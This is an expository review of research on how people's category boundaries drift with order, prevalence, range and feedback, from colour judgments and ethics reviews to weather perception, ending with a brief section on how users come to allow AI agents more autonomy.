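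None of these patterns is firm yet, because the tasks differ in several ways at once. In the cup series, for example, people gave a verbal answer and saw many clear cases before the boundary, both of which favour an early switch. But the steps were tiny and people went through the series only once, which favours a late one. Zhan and colleagues have published the raw answers, so researchers could fit a switch point to each order to see which influence was stronger for an ordinary vague noun. Van Geert also points out that researchers have yet to test whether a person's attraction and repulsion carry over from one task to another.

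## When clear cases become rare or the range of items shifts

A boundary can move even when people see the items in random order. Suppose someone is judging blue–green patches and an experimenter gradually removes most of the clear greens. The person will probably start calling some patches green that they previously called blue. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change, in which a category widens when its clear members become rare. A range effect occurs when the experimenter changes which items are in the set, for instance by dropping the bluest patch and adding a greener one, and the boundary moves towards the middle of the new set.

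### Blue dots, threatening faces and research proposals

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, each for half a second, and asked whether each was blue. The colours came from a scale of 100 shades between purple and blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the scale throughout. For the other, that share was 50 per cent for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6 per cent by dot 351 and stayed there.

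When blue dots became rare, people began to call middle shades blue that they had earlier called not blue. People's judgments did not change from start to end when the share of blue dots stayed constant.

Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*. Younger adults who saw blue dots become rare answered "blue" to a dot a third of the way from purple to blue 19 per cent of the time in the first 200 trials and 73 per cent of the time in the last 200. The order effects in colour naming were much smaller, at an estimated 14 to 24 percentage points for the middle patch.

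Levari and colleagues found the same widening with faces. They showed 48 students 800 computer-generated faces, drawn from a scale of 60, and asked whether each person was a threat. As threatening faces became rare, students began to see a threat in faces they had earlier judged harmless.

In the last experiment, 84 students played members of a board that reviews proposed studies on people, and each approved or rejected 240 short proposals. The experimenters had used online raters' scores to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them that it relieves itching. Unethical proposals made up a third of the first 96, and their share then fell in steps to about 4 per cent. Students who saw this decline rejected more of the ambiguous proposals at the end than at the start. When Devine and colleagues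 repeated the task, the rate at which younger adults rejected a proposal about a third of the way up the ethical scale rose from 33 to 50 per cent.

In the ethics experiment, people read proposals, so their standard must have changed at a later stage than vision. This rules out the simple explanation that the eye gets used to purple and so sees the next dot as bluer.

Whether such a shift is a mistake depends on the word. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen.

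### Warnings, instructions and payment

Levari and colleagues tried several ways to remove the effect in the dot task. They told one group of students that blue dots would become less common, and the students' concept of blue still widened. They asked others to give the same answer if they saw the same dot again later, and promised some of these students a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. The concept widened in these groups too.

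The bonus may have helped a little. On the experimenters' statistical measure, the change was about 30 per cent smaller with both the instruction and the bonus than with neither. But it was about 27 per cent larger with the instruction alone, which is hard to explain if trying to be consistent helps. The measure combines the dot's colour, the trial number and the group, so these percentages do not show how far the boundary moved along the scale.

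The instruction was also difficult to follow, because a student would have had to remember how they had classified one of 100 similar shades several hundred dots earlier. The result shows that good intentions and a small reward are not enough to keep people consistent. They might do better with a written rule or a record of their earlier decisions.

More time per item might also reduce the effect. Devine and colleagues note that the original experiments found the smallest effect with the research proposals, where people took about five seconds per item, compared with less than one second for the dots. Slower answers leave more time between items and may also reflect more careful thought, and the experiments do not separate these explanations.

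In another version, the share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 6 per cent all at once, and people's concept of blue widened about as much as it did when the decline was gradual. This differs from hysteresis in the "say"–"stay" experiments, which seemed to depend on gradual change. When the share of blue dots rose from 6 to 50 per cent, the concept narrowed.

### What feedback does

The widening was surprising because research on visual search had found the opposite. When weapons are rare in X-ray images of luggage, people searching for them miss a larger share and become less willing to call a doubtful shape a weapon. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

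Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed that both effects can occur in the same people with the same dots. They tested 60 people online and analysed the answers of 51. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without, and in both cases the share of blue dots fell from 50 to 10 per cent after the first 200. In the feedback condition, people were told after each answer whether it was right, and every shade in the blue half of the scale counted as blue. Once blue dots were rare, people called more of the middle shades blue without feedback but fewer with it, and with feedback they also missed some of the clearest blues.

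Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who get no feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and relax their standard. In their account, people who get feedback notice instead that most of their mistakes are now purple dots that they called blue, so they become stricter.

The stricter standard makes sense for someone who wants to be right as often as possible. If nine in ten dots come from the purple half, a dot that looks exactly halfway is about nine times as likely to come from the purple half as from the blue half. So with feedback the boundary still shifts, but in the opposite direction.

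The influence of feedback also lasts for a while. In a second experiment, 48 people judged shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. Those who began without feedback showed the widening, but those who had just finished the part with feedback did not. They may have learned that rounded shapes were rare and kept that expectation. *How one block of trials influences the next* also describes lasting effects of prevalence and feedback in a large online study of skin lesion images.

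Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar contrast in visual search. People looked for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 80 per cent of displays in some blocks and 20 per cent in others. The 106 people who received feedback missed the T more often when it was rare. The 98 people without feedback did not, but they more often reported a T that was not there.

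However, withholding feedback does not always widen a category. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications on visual search. On average, people became much stricter when targets were rare, and feedback after every trial made this shift about one standard deviation larger. The paper also describes experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells. In these tasks, people without feedback became neither stricter nor reliably more lenient when targets were rare.

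Feedback given only at the end of a block made no reliable difference in the combined results, but all the evidence on this came from one publication. If immediate feedback is necessary, people will rarely get it when they apply vague words. An experimenter can declare that shade 51 is blue and shade 50 is not, but nobody can tell a member of an ethics board after each decision whether an ambiguous proposal was really unethical.

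### Bodies, older adults and a neural network

Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, question whether the effect holds for every kind of judgement. They report no new experiments with people but cite studies of body size. Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization*, describes one in which an excess of thin bodies changed what women considered a normal weight. Albrecht and Spektor contrast this with a 2024 study in which changing the share of thin bodies did not affect young men's judgements of male bodies. They suggest that the effect may depend on what people have learned to care about in a given area of life.

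The exception is narrower than this suggests, because the same 2024 study found that young men's judgements did shift when the share of muscular bodies changed. Perhaps each group mainly attends to the feature by which its own members are judged. If so, a category could widen in any area of life where people attend to the feature that has become rare.

Among the 60 older adults whom Devine and colleagues tested, "blue" answers to the dot a third of the way along the scale rose from 30 to 58 per cent, a smaller rise than in younger adults. The older adults showed no significant effect in the ethics task.

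Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network that processes items in sequence to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into two categories, then tested it on a set in which high numbers were rare. The network correctly classified almost all the low numbers but only 61 per cent of the high ones, the opposite of the human effect. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that learning from a sequence is not enough to produce the widening.

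But the network was trained on correct labels to reduce its errors. This makes it more like the people in Lyu's experiments who had received feedback, and they became stricter too. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether a system that never learned the right answers would widen its categories as people do.

### Range and rank

In 1965, the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a theory that connects prevalence-induced concept change with range effects. According to this range–frequency theory, people judge an item partly by its position between the lowest and highest items they have seen, and partly by its rank among all of them. In symbols,

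J = w·R + (1 − w)·F

R is the item's position in the range, from 0 for the lowest item to 1 for the highest. F is the share of items below it, and w is the weight of the range.

As an invented example, number the shades from 0, the purplest, to 100, the bluest. Suppose a person gives range and rank equal weight and answers "blue" when J is above 0.5. If half the dots come from each half of the scale, shade 50 has R = 0.5 and F = 0.5, so the boundary is at 50. If only 6 per cent of the dots come from the blue half, shade 50 is still in the middle of the range, but it is now bluer than 94 per cent of the dots. The boundary moves to the shade x at which

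0.5·(x/100) + 0.5·(0.94x/50) = 0.5

which gives x ≈ 35. The last row of the table adds dots that are bluer than any in the original scale.

| Dots shown | R of shade 50 | F of shade 50 | Boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half from the blue half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 6 per cent from the blue half | 0.50 | 0.94 | 35 |
| 6 per cent from the blue half, with the scale extended to 150 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 39 |

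Extending the scale moves the boundary part of the way back, because shade 50 is now only a third of the way along the range. Levari tested this prediction in 2022. According to Albrecht and Spektor, adding more extreme members of the rare category reduced or eliminated the widening. In the example, the boundary would return to 50 if range had a weight of 0.8 and the scale extended to about 128.

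This result is difficult to explain if people only keep track of how often they say "blue". Extremely blue dots are still blue, so adding them without making blue dots more common should leave people with the same reason to relax their standard. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* gives another reason to doubt that explanation. People in its task rated how similar colours were without ever sorting them into categories, yet their ratings differed depending on whether the colours came equally from two categories or 90 per cent from one.

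Range–frequency theory explains why an abrupt decline in blue dots shifts the boundary as much as a gradual one, and why the shift reverses when blue dots become common. It could also explain why warnings fail, if people compare items with recent ones automatically. It does not explain why feedback reverses the effect, so people who receive feedback must be using other information as well. It also does not predict how long the new boundary lasts once the old mix returns.

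### A range that moves

In the dot experiments, the frequencies of the colours changed but the lowest and highest colours stayed the same. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* (Aizenman, Goll and colleagues, 2026) changed the range of colours. In a virtual-reality game, twenty people held a blue saber and a green saber while cubes with a coloured stripe flew towards them, about one every 1.1 seconds. They had to strike each cube with the saber whose colour best matched the stripe. Each block lasted 16 minutes and contained about 840 cubes.

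The basic set had seven colours, with the usual border between blue and green in the middle. To make a bluer set, the experimenters replaced the greenest colour with another blue, and they did the reverse to make a greener set. The colour that people struck equally often with either saber moved in the same direction as the set, but about half as far. The same happened with pink and purple.

In this first experiment, the sabers had the two end colours of each set, so they changed when the set did. Someone who only compared each cube with the two sabers would have moved the boundary by the full amount. The half shift could mean that people did match colours, but that something more stable limited how far the boundary moved.

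Three further experiments tested other explanations:

- With ten new players, the experimenters adjusted the frequencies so that people used each saber about equally often. The boundary still moved, so people were not just trying to balance their answers.
- With twenty others, they kept the sabers the same colour in every block. The boundary still moved about halfway.
- With another ten, they used only shades of green, so the set contained no border between two colour categories. The boundary between the two sabers again moved part of the way.

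The experiment with fixed sabers is the best evidence for a range effect, because simple matching would have left the boundary where it was. It also suggests that showing people examples is not a reliable remedy. In the earlier colour-naming experiments, the order effect disappeared when people could see the two end colours. Here, people could see the same two examples throughout, but the boundary still followed the range. Lyu and colleagues likewise report that showing examples made no difference to prevalence effects.

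The experiment with green shades tests whether the border between two colour words keeps the boundary from moving the full distance. The boundary still fell short when that border was gone. Aizenman and colleagues suggest that people might use another fixed point, such as the green that looks neither yellowish nor bluish. They conclude that colour words matter little in quick decisions of this kind. But their players never used a colour word, so the game cannot show how far the boundary of "blue" would move when people name colours.

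Aizenman and colleagues explain the partial shift as a compromise between what people see and what they expect from the rest of the set. To produce this shift, expectation must have moved the reference level, the standard with which people compare each new item, more than it changed how the item itself looks. Suppose the boundary is at patch 8 of the blue–green series and the set moves so that its middle is patch 9. If expectation made each patch look closer to patch 9, patch 8 would look greener, and people would start to answer "green" below patch 8. The players' boundary instead moved up, to the equivalent of about 8.5.

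### Comparison with the item just before

People may use just the previous item as a reference level, rather than hundreds of items. In 2002, Neil Stewart, Gordon Brown and Nick Chater studied how people sort simple stimuli, such as tones, into two categories. People classified a borderline tone more accurately after a distant tone from the other category than after a distant tone from the same category. Stewart and colleagues proposed that people are poor at judging a tone's absolute pitch, so they compare it with the previous tone, changing category if the two are very different and repeating their last answer if they are similar.

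This strategy can lead a person to label the same patch differently depending on which patch came before it. Patch 8 is seven steps greener than patch 1, a clear blue, so a person who has just seen patch 1 calls patch 8 "green". But patch 8 is almost the same as patch 7, so a person who has just called patch 7 "blue" calls patch 8 "blue" too. A random series of mostly blue patches contains many large jumps, which make middle patches seem green, as in prevalence-induced concept change. A forced march contains only small steps, which favours hysteresis.

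The strategy can't explain people's answers on its own, because a person who used nothing else on a forced march would never change their answer. It also fails to predict the enhanced contrast in colour naming. People must have some longer-lasting idea of blue and green as well.

James Hampton, Zachary Estes and Claire Simmons found in 2005 that when people categorized colours in pairs, they tended to push their judgement of one colour away from the other, but only when the other colour was relevant to the decision. Ordinary visual contrast did not account for this effect, which also appeared with pictures of everyday kinds of things. So contrast with a neighbouring item probably arises when people compare items and is not confined to colour vision.

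Robert Wilson, who worked with Devine, combined the influence of earlier items and earlier answers in one model. It resembles the account of attraction and repulsion in the dot-grid experiments. With signs chosen so that both weights are positive, the log-odds of answering "blue" are

b + s·x − r·F + a·C

Here x is the blueness of the current dot, s is the weight given to x, and b is a general bias towards answering "blue". F is a running record of earlier dots and C is a running record of earlier answers, both of which give the most weight to recent trials. The weight r measures repulsion from earlier dots, and the weight a measures attraction to earlier answers.

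Suppose blueness runs from −1 to 1. If equal numbers of dots come from each half of the range, their average blueness is 0. If only 6 per cent come from the blue half, the average is about −0.44. F is then usually negative, so the repulsion term, −r·F, makes "blue" more likely for every new dot. But most of the recent answers have been "not blue", so the term a·C makes "blue" less likely. The category "blue" widens if repulsion is the stronger of the two effects.

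Wilson found that these influences are present even when the mix of items stays the same, and that their strength predicts how much the boundary will move when the mix later changes. On this account, prevalence-induced concept change needs no special mechanism. It happens because small effects of one item on the next add up when most items come from the same side of the boundary.

In the model, older adults' earlier answers had a slightly stronger and longer-lasting influence on their next one. This tendency to repeat themselves, usually considered a weakness, may have kept their boundary steadier, so their concept of blue widened less. The model showed no such difference in the ethics task, so it does not explain why older adults had no effect there.

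### A change in the mix and a change of direction

In an experiment on direction, some people go through fifteen colour patches in rising order and others in falling order. Everyone sees each patch once, so the range and proportions are the same and only the order differs. In an experiment on prevalence or range, the experimenter changes which items people see, or how often. The items come in random order, so the colours don't move steadily in one direction.

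But when a person reaches patch 8, halfway through a forced march, they have seen patches from only one side of it, 1 to 7 in rising order or 15 to 9 in falling order. If the reference level follows these patches, as in the memory explanation of the colour-naming results, this one-sided mix alone could produce enhanced contrast.

A small shift in the boundary would be enough to produce the order effect found in colour naming. Suppose a person's boundary moves a tenth of the way from patch 8 towards the average of the patches seen so far. They will then switch at about 7.6 in rising order and 8.4 in falling order. This gap of 0.8 steps is within the range of half a step to one step found in colour naming. If the boundary moved halfway towards the average, as it did towards the middle of the set in the virtual-reality game, the switch points would be 5.3 and 10.7, much further apart than in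 the colour experiments. The effect may be smaller in the colour experiments because people went through the series several times and so remembered both ends.

The mix can't explain hysteresis, which requires an opposing influence such as attraction to the last answer.

An experimenter could separate the effects of the mix and the direction of change by shuffling patches 1 to 6, then showing patch 7 and finally patch 8. People would see the same mix as in rising order, with patch 7 still just before patch 8, but without a steady change. If they called patch 8 green as often as they do on a forced march, the mix and the preceding patch would be enough to explain the early switch. If they called it green less often, the direction of change, or people's expectation that it would continue, would have an effect of its own.

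## Gradual change in other people's conduct and in the weather

In the experiments described so far, people judged colours, sounds, shapes or short texts, mostly within a single session. Standards for honest conduct and normal weather can drift over years. But the evidence about conduct is weak, because one of the two researchers who published the best-known experiments no longer stands by them.

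A person who comes to accept something they would once have rejected may have moved the boundary of "acceptable", failed to notice the change, or learned something that makes the new verdict reasonable. An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing the person the first and last items side by side and correcting any false beliefs about them. Someone who hadn't noticed the change would probably withdraw their verdict on seeing the two items together. Someone who had relied on false information would withdraw it once corrected, and someone who had moved the boundary would keep it.

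### Jars of pennies

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, ran four experiments to test whether people accept misreporting more readily when it grows in small steps. In one, 76 people saw 16 photographs of a jar that always held about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the true amount.

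For half the participants, the estimate stayed at about $10 for ten rounds and jumped to $14 in the eleventh. For the others, it rose by about 40 cents a round to $14 in the eleventh. Both groups saw the same estimates from then on. Over the last six rounds, people approved 52 per cent of the estimates after the gradual rise and 24 per cent after the jump.

Approvers earned 4 per cent of each estimate they approved and nothing for those they rejected. The computer checked one estimate in ten and fined them $5 if they had approved one that was more than 10 per cent wrong. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents, while the expected fine for a false one was 50 cents, so even someone who was sure it was false had a slight financial reason to approve it. Later experiments changed the payment.

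| Payment to the approver | People | Approval after gradual rise | Approval after jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the estimate, with possible fine | 76 | 52% | 24% |
| The same, in a later experiment | 73 | 56% | 32% |
| Fixed fee | 75 | 31% | 16% |
| $1 for each correct verdict | 65 | 19% | 3% |

The gap remained when people had nothing to gain from approving a false estimate, so greed can't be the whole explanation.

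Learning could explain part of the effect, because people cannot count the pennies in a photograph and can reasonably treat a series of estimates as evidence. In another experiment, 74 people judged twelve estimates and then guessed the amount in the jar. The average guess was $11.14 after the gradual rise and $10.23 after the jump. But $14 is within 10 per cent of the truth only if the jar holds at least $12.73. If the guesses were roughly normally distributed with the reported standard deviation of $1.32, only about 11 per cent of the gradual group thought the jar held that much. That group had approved 43 per cent of the $14 estimates, so changed beliefs would explain only some of the approvals.

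Gino and Bazerman thought people had partly failed to notice the change. After a gradual rise, people decided faster, in 5.6 seconds instead of 7.4. They also completed fewer of twelve word fragments with words about wrongdoing, such as "cheat" for "CH___", averaging 0.96 instead of 1.34. But someone who had come to believe the estimates would also decide quickly and have no reason to think about cheating. Gino and Bazerman acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people missed the change or noticed it without seeing it as unethical.

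The experiments also had no group that saw the $14 estimates without any earlier ones. Like the random series in the colour experiments, such a group would have shown whether the gradual rise made people more lenient or the jump made them stricter.

In the first experiment, people in the gradual group approved 26 per cent of estimates in round 11 and 61 per cent in round 12, although the two estimates differed by only a cent. This difference in approval is larger than the one between the two groups, but it has little to do with gradual change. The jar may have looked emptier in the photograph for round 11.

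### A failed replication

Max Bazerman withdrew support for the paper in February 2025. In a statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's coauthors describe where their data came from, Bazerman reported taking part in a direct replication of one representative experiment. The replication did not confirm the original result, and Bazerman had "lost faith in the paper's claims". Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments. Bazerman never had access to the raw data and does not have the data needed to reproduce the results.

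Gino's other work is a further reason for doubt. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* began a series of posts about evidence of fraud in four papers that Gino co-wrote, which did not include the penny-jar paper. A Harvard committee found that Gino had committed research misconduct (Amabile, Kaplan and Cole, *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino*, 2023). Gino still denies wrongdoing, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an Academic Scandal*.

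The paper also miscalculates a chi-squared test for the experiment in which people made their own guesses. The test is based on 200 judgements, but 74 people judged two estimates each, which makes only 148. The published value of 24.10 comes from treating the approval rates of 43 and 12 per cent as counts out of 100. The correct value is about 17.9, which is still significant, though the test wrongly treats two answers from the same person as independent.

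Research on dishonesty also has wider problems. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš analysed 286 test statistics from 99 articles and concluded that few of the results were likely to replicate and that many studies were missing from the published record.

In a related test, Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020, *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*) asked professional auditors to assess the risk of fraud in a company where a financial executive either had or had not broken a minor rule before deciding whether to overstate earnings. The earlier breach made no difference to their assessments. This is only indirect evidence about gradual change, because the study used a single minor breach rather than a series of growing ones.

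Research on people's own conduct is divided. In *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, Jacobs describes four experiments that contradict the idea that people slide into corruption by small steps. But *The Slippery Slope* (2015) and *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) found that gradual change makes it easier for people to behave dishonestly. Someone who cheats has a reason to excuse each step, whereas an observer may not, so these studies can't replace the penny-jar experiments. It is still unclear whether observers tolerate misconduct more when it grows slowly.

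### From one accepted case to the next

A slippery slope argument opposes a proposal on the grounds that accepting it would lead people to accept something worse later. For example, someone may oppose legalizing cannabis because people might then come to see cocaine as acceptable too. Textbooks often treat this kind of argument as a fallacy. But it can be reasonable to reject a harmless proposal if

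(p₁ − p₀) × L > G

Here p₁ is the probability of the bad outcome if the proposal goes ahead, p₀ is its probability otherwise, L is the harm the outcome would do, and G is the benefit of the proposal. In *The Slippery Slope Argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) asked 60 students to rate slippery slope arguments, including one against legalizing voluntary euthanasia. The students found the arguments more convincing when the outcome was more likely and when it was worse.

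Another 60 students took part in a test of how the slide might happen. They read about a fictional Finnish scheme that protects land with an unusually high number of large animal species. Areas with 224 and 259 species qualified, while areas with 114 and 149 did not. Some students also read that an area with 194 species had qualified, while others read that one with 218 had. They then decided whether an area with 179 species should qualify. Of the 15 students who had read about the area with 194 species, 11 said yes, compared with none of the 15 who had read about the area with 218.

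The remaining 30 students rated the argument that the further area should not be protected because the area with 179 species would then gain protection too. Their average rating was 4 when the further area had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. They found the argument stronger at 194 species, the same case in which others extended the category. Still, 4 is below the middle of the 0–10 scale that students used for the other arguments.

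The decisions about the land are what we would expect if people put a new area in the same category as the known area with the closest number of species. A new area with 179 species qualifies because it is closer to the known area with 194 (a difference of 15) than to the one with 149 (a difference of 30). If an area with 218 species replaces the one with 194, the area with 149 becomes the closest, and the new area doesn't qualify.

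Under this rule, the boundary also cannot slide past a case that people have firmly rejected. Once the area with 179 species qualifies, the boundary lies halfway between 149 and 179, at 164. An area with 165 species can then qualify, which moves the boundary to 157. The boundary keeps approaching 149, the rejected case, but never passes it, because each new case moves it at most half of the remaining distance. The slide would have no such limit if nobody had rejected a case, or if people had forgotten the rejection.

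The students in this experiment had good reason to extend the category, because an official decision to protect an area with 194 species is evidence about where the authorities draw the line. They also saw all the numbers at once, so they could not have overlooked a gradual change. An experimenter could test whether the students' own standard had moved as well by telling them that the area with 194 species had qualified by a clerical error. Students who had only inferred the authorities' boundary from the decision should then return to the old one.

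In *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) again found that slippery slope arguments were stronger when people put similar items in the same category. In a further experiment, people's confidence in their categorization predicted how strong they found an argument, and this relationship depended on how similar the two ends of the slope were.

These results better support arguments about a short step between similar cases than predictions of a long slide. Egré et al. open their chapter on the sorites in psychology with slippery slope arguments to show why probability matters. In a chain of ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of following from the last, the chance of reaching the end is about 35 per cent. The experiment with the Finnish land tested one step, so it does not show how quickly the chance of acceptance falls over further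 steps.

A slippery slope can also exist without any change in categories. Corner and colleagues describe an example from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in which some voters prefer no identity cards to compulsory ones, and compulsory ones to a costly mixed system. Introducing voluntary cards could lead these voters to support compulsory cards without changing their opinion of them. *And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025) notes that few researchers have studied what makes people think in terms of slippery slopes, and that an argument's persuasiveness also depends on who makes it.

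### Weather that stops being remarkable

Weather provides a test of gradual change over years. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, sent between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a list of words to find posts about the weather and checked the method by hand on 6,000 posts.

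For each county and week, the researchers compared the temperature with the average for the same week in 1981–1990. They estimated how the number of weather posts depended on the current temperature and on the county's temperatures over the previous 15 years. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud cover, the number of Twitter users, lasting differences between counties, and the season.

People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and time of year. In cold weather, they posted more when the temperature was 3 °C below the old average, but this effect disappeared after more than five years of similar cold. In hot, humid weather, the effect of unusual heat faded faster, although the estimate was less precise. When the researchers included drier places, the initial effect of heat was smaller and the estimates became very uncertain.

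Moore and colleagues concluded that people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier, with the period from two to four years earlier counting most. The posts cover less than three years, so the researchers inferred the pace of adjustment by comparing places with different weather histories, rather than by following people as they got used to a new climate.

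A standard that moves this quickly can hide a steady trend. Suppose the temperature rises by r degrees a year and people compare each year with a baseline that is, on average, L years old. The difference they notice is then

rt − r(t − L) = rL

where t is the number of years since the warming began. The result does not depend on t. With warming of 0.05 °C a year and a baseline four years old, the difference is always 0.2 °C, even after 50 years, when the total warming is 2.5 °C.

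Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 climate simulations of the United States under very high emissions. In the simulations, the country became much hotter during the century, but an average of 26 per cent of years were colder than people would have expected from recent experience. This projection assumes that people will keep adjusting at the same pace, even to temperatures far outside the range in the data.

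In colour naming, a reference level that follows recent items would make people switch early, but with the weather it makes them slower to call a temperature unusual. This may be because the reference level starts in a different place. Someone who already knows both blue and green has a boundary near the middle of the series, and a run of blue patches moves it towards blue. If people have known only a cooler climate, their reference level starts at the cool end, and each warmer year raises it. If this is right, a moving reference level should delay the switch when people have never experienced the far end of the series.

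Whether this drift is a mistake depends on the question people are answering. "Unusual" means roughly "rare in recent experience", so people can reasonably stop using the word for a temperature that now occurs every year. Concluding that the climate had not changed would be a mistake, but the number of posts does not show whether people drew that conclusion. They may know that summers are hotter and no longer find it worth mentioning.

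The researchers also measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather, to find out whether people had become comfortable with the new temperatures. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure, so the heat or cold apparently still bothered people long after they had stopped remarking on it. Moore and colleagues therefore describe the change as a shift in expectations with little adaptation.

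Researchers could learn more by asking the same people every year whether the week's temperature was unusual, whether it was dangerous, and how it compared with 20 years earlier. People who called the heat normal but knew that it had increased would have made a reasonable update, while those who did not know would have missed the change. People who knew about the increase but stopped calling the same temperature dangerous, though they were no better protected from it, would have moved their boundary for danger when they should not have.

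### Frozen lakes and rising temperatures

People may notice a gradual change more easily if they see it as a series of yes/no events. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, using climate charts for a fictional town. One group saw the town's winter temperatures over the years, and the other saw whether its lake had frozen each winter. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' account of the work, they matched the strength of the trend in the two charts and tested more than 700 people.

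Those who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more. They also thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen the temperatures. The difference in perceived impact was about 0.4 standard deviations. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61 per cent of the time. The researchers found similar results with data from real lakes.

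In another experiment, about 400 people saw one of the two kinds of chart and answered whether the data contained a noticeable shift. Those shown yes/no data were more likely to report a shift, and they agreed more closely on the year. The researchers call this an "illusion" of sudden change, because the underlying trend was gradual.

A gradual trend can produce this impression when it crosses a threshold. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the average winter temperature is below 0 °C, and that temperature varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. If the long-term average rises steadily from −2 °C to 2 °C, the chance of freezing falls from about 91 per cent to about 9 per cent. A chart of whether the lake froze each winter would begin with mostly "yes" and end with mostly "no", while a temperature chart would show a rise of less than three standard deviations.

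Liu's experiments concern how easily people notice a change. They do not show that anyone's standard for normal weather had moved, because people saw the whole record at once and did not have to remember earlier winters or judge them one by one. The higher ratings with the yes/no chart are not necessarily more accurate, since that chart also made people see a sudden shift that was not there.

The two charts differed in subject as well as format. PreventionWeb's *How clear and simple data visualizations bring climate crisis home* describes the yes/no chart as a record of a change like the loss of skating when a lake no longer freezes. The researchers accept that emotional connection and ease of understanding may have contributed to the effect. An experimenter could remove the difference in subject by showing one group the winter temperatures and the other a chart of whether each winter was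 warmer than 0 °C. If the second group still saw a larger change, the yes/no format would be responsible.

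## How people respond to AI systems that act with more autonomy

AI autonomy is how much an AI system does without a person approving or directing each step. It has grown gradually, and people who use AI systems a lot tend to allow more of it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. This difference does not establish that the boundary of "too autonomous" moved because people met the milder cases first. People may have learned that the system is reliable, only satisfied users may have stayed, or the tasks may have changed.

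Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the web found no study that directly tested for an order effect by showing people AI systems, robots or vehicles in rising, falling and random order of autonomy and asking which were acceptable.

### The nearest experiments

The closest designs varied an automated aid's accuracy rather than its autonomy. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked people whether an image contained more blue or more orange when the split was 51 to 49. People answered, saw the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. For 40 people the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent over 300 trials, and for another 40 it fell from 100 to 50.

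The two groups said they trusted the aid equally, and their stated trust did not follow its accuracy, but their behaviour did. When the aid disagreed with them, people in the rising group tended to adopt its answer more often as the session went on, and people in the falling group less often. So what people say about trusting a system can differ from how much they rely on it.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, used the same two directions with 80 people but told them after each trial whether they had been right. This time, people who started with the accurate aid trusted it more throughout, even after its accuracy had fallen to chance. Their first impression may have lasted, much as the starting category does in hysteresis.

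The evidence is weaker than it looks from the published test. The test has 452 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations, but 80 people in two groups provide only 78. The researchers seem to have counted several ratings from one person as independent. If each person's ratings hardly changed during the session, the test statistic would fall from 28.1 to about 4.7, and the p-value would rise from below 0.001 to about 0.03. Neither experiment used a random order, and a trust rating does not measure where a person would draw a line.

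Other experiments varied autonomy but not the order in which people saw its levels. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), some participants read about an assistant with autonomy and others about one without it. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compared no autonomy, full autonomy and an intermediate level at which the agent turns to a person for critical decisions. Such comparisons can show whether the level of autonomy matters, but not whether people judge a level differently after seeing lower ones.

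In *Robocalypse?*, people who imagined a highly autonomous robot rated its behaviour as more socially acceptable (4.99 on average) than people who imagined a less autonomous one (4.54). But the first robot seemed only slightly more autonomous than the second (4.55 against 4.18), so something else in the descriptions may explain the result.

At least some research on automated vehicles has used random order. In *Randomised versus fixed trial order in repeated exposure VR studies*, Alam and Bazilinskyy (2026) had 50 people go through 40 virtual encounters with such vehicles in individual random orders and another 50 go through them in one fixed sequence. They point out that later trials in a fixed sequence may contain a different mixture of conditions from earlier ones, so an experimenter can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of the mixture.

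### Why autonomy comes in degrees

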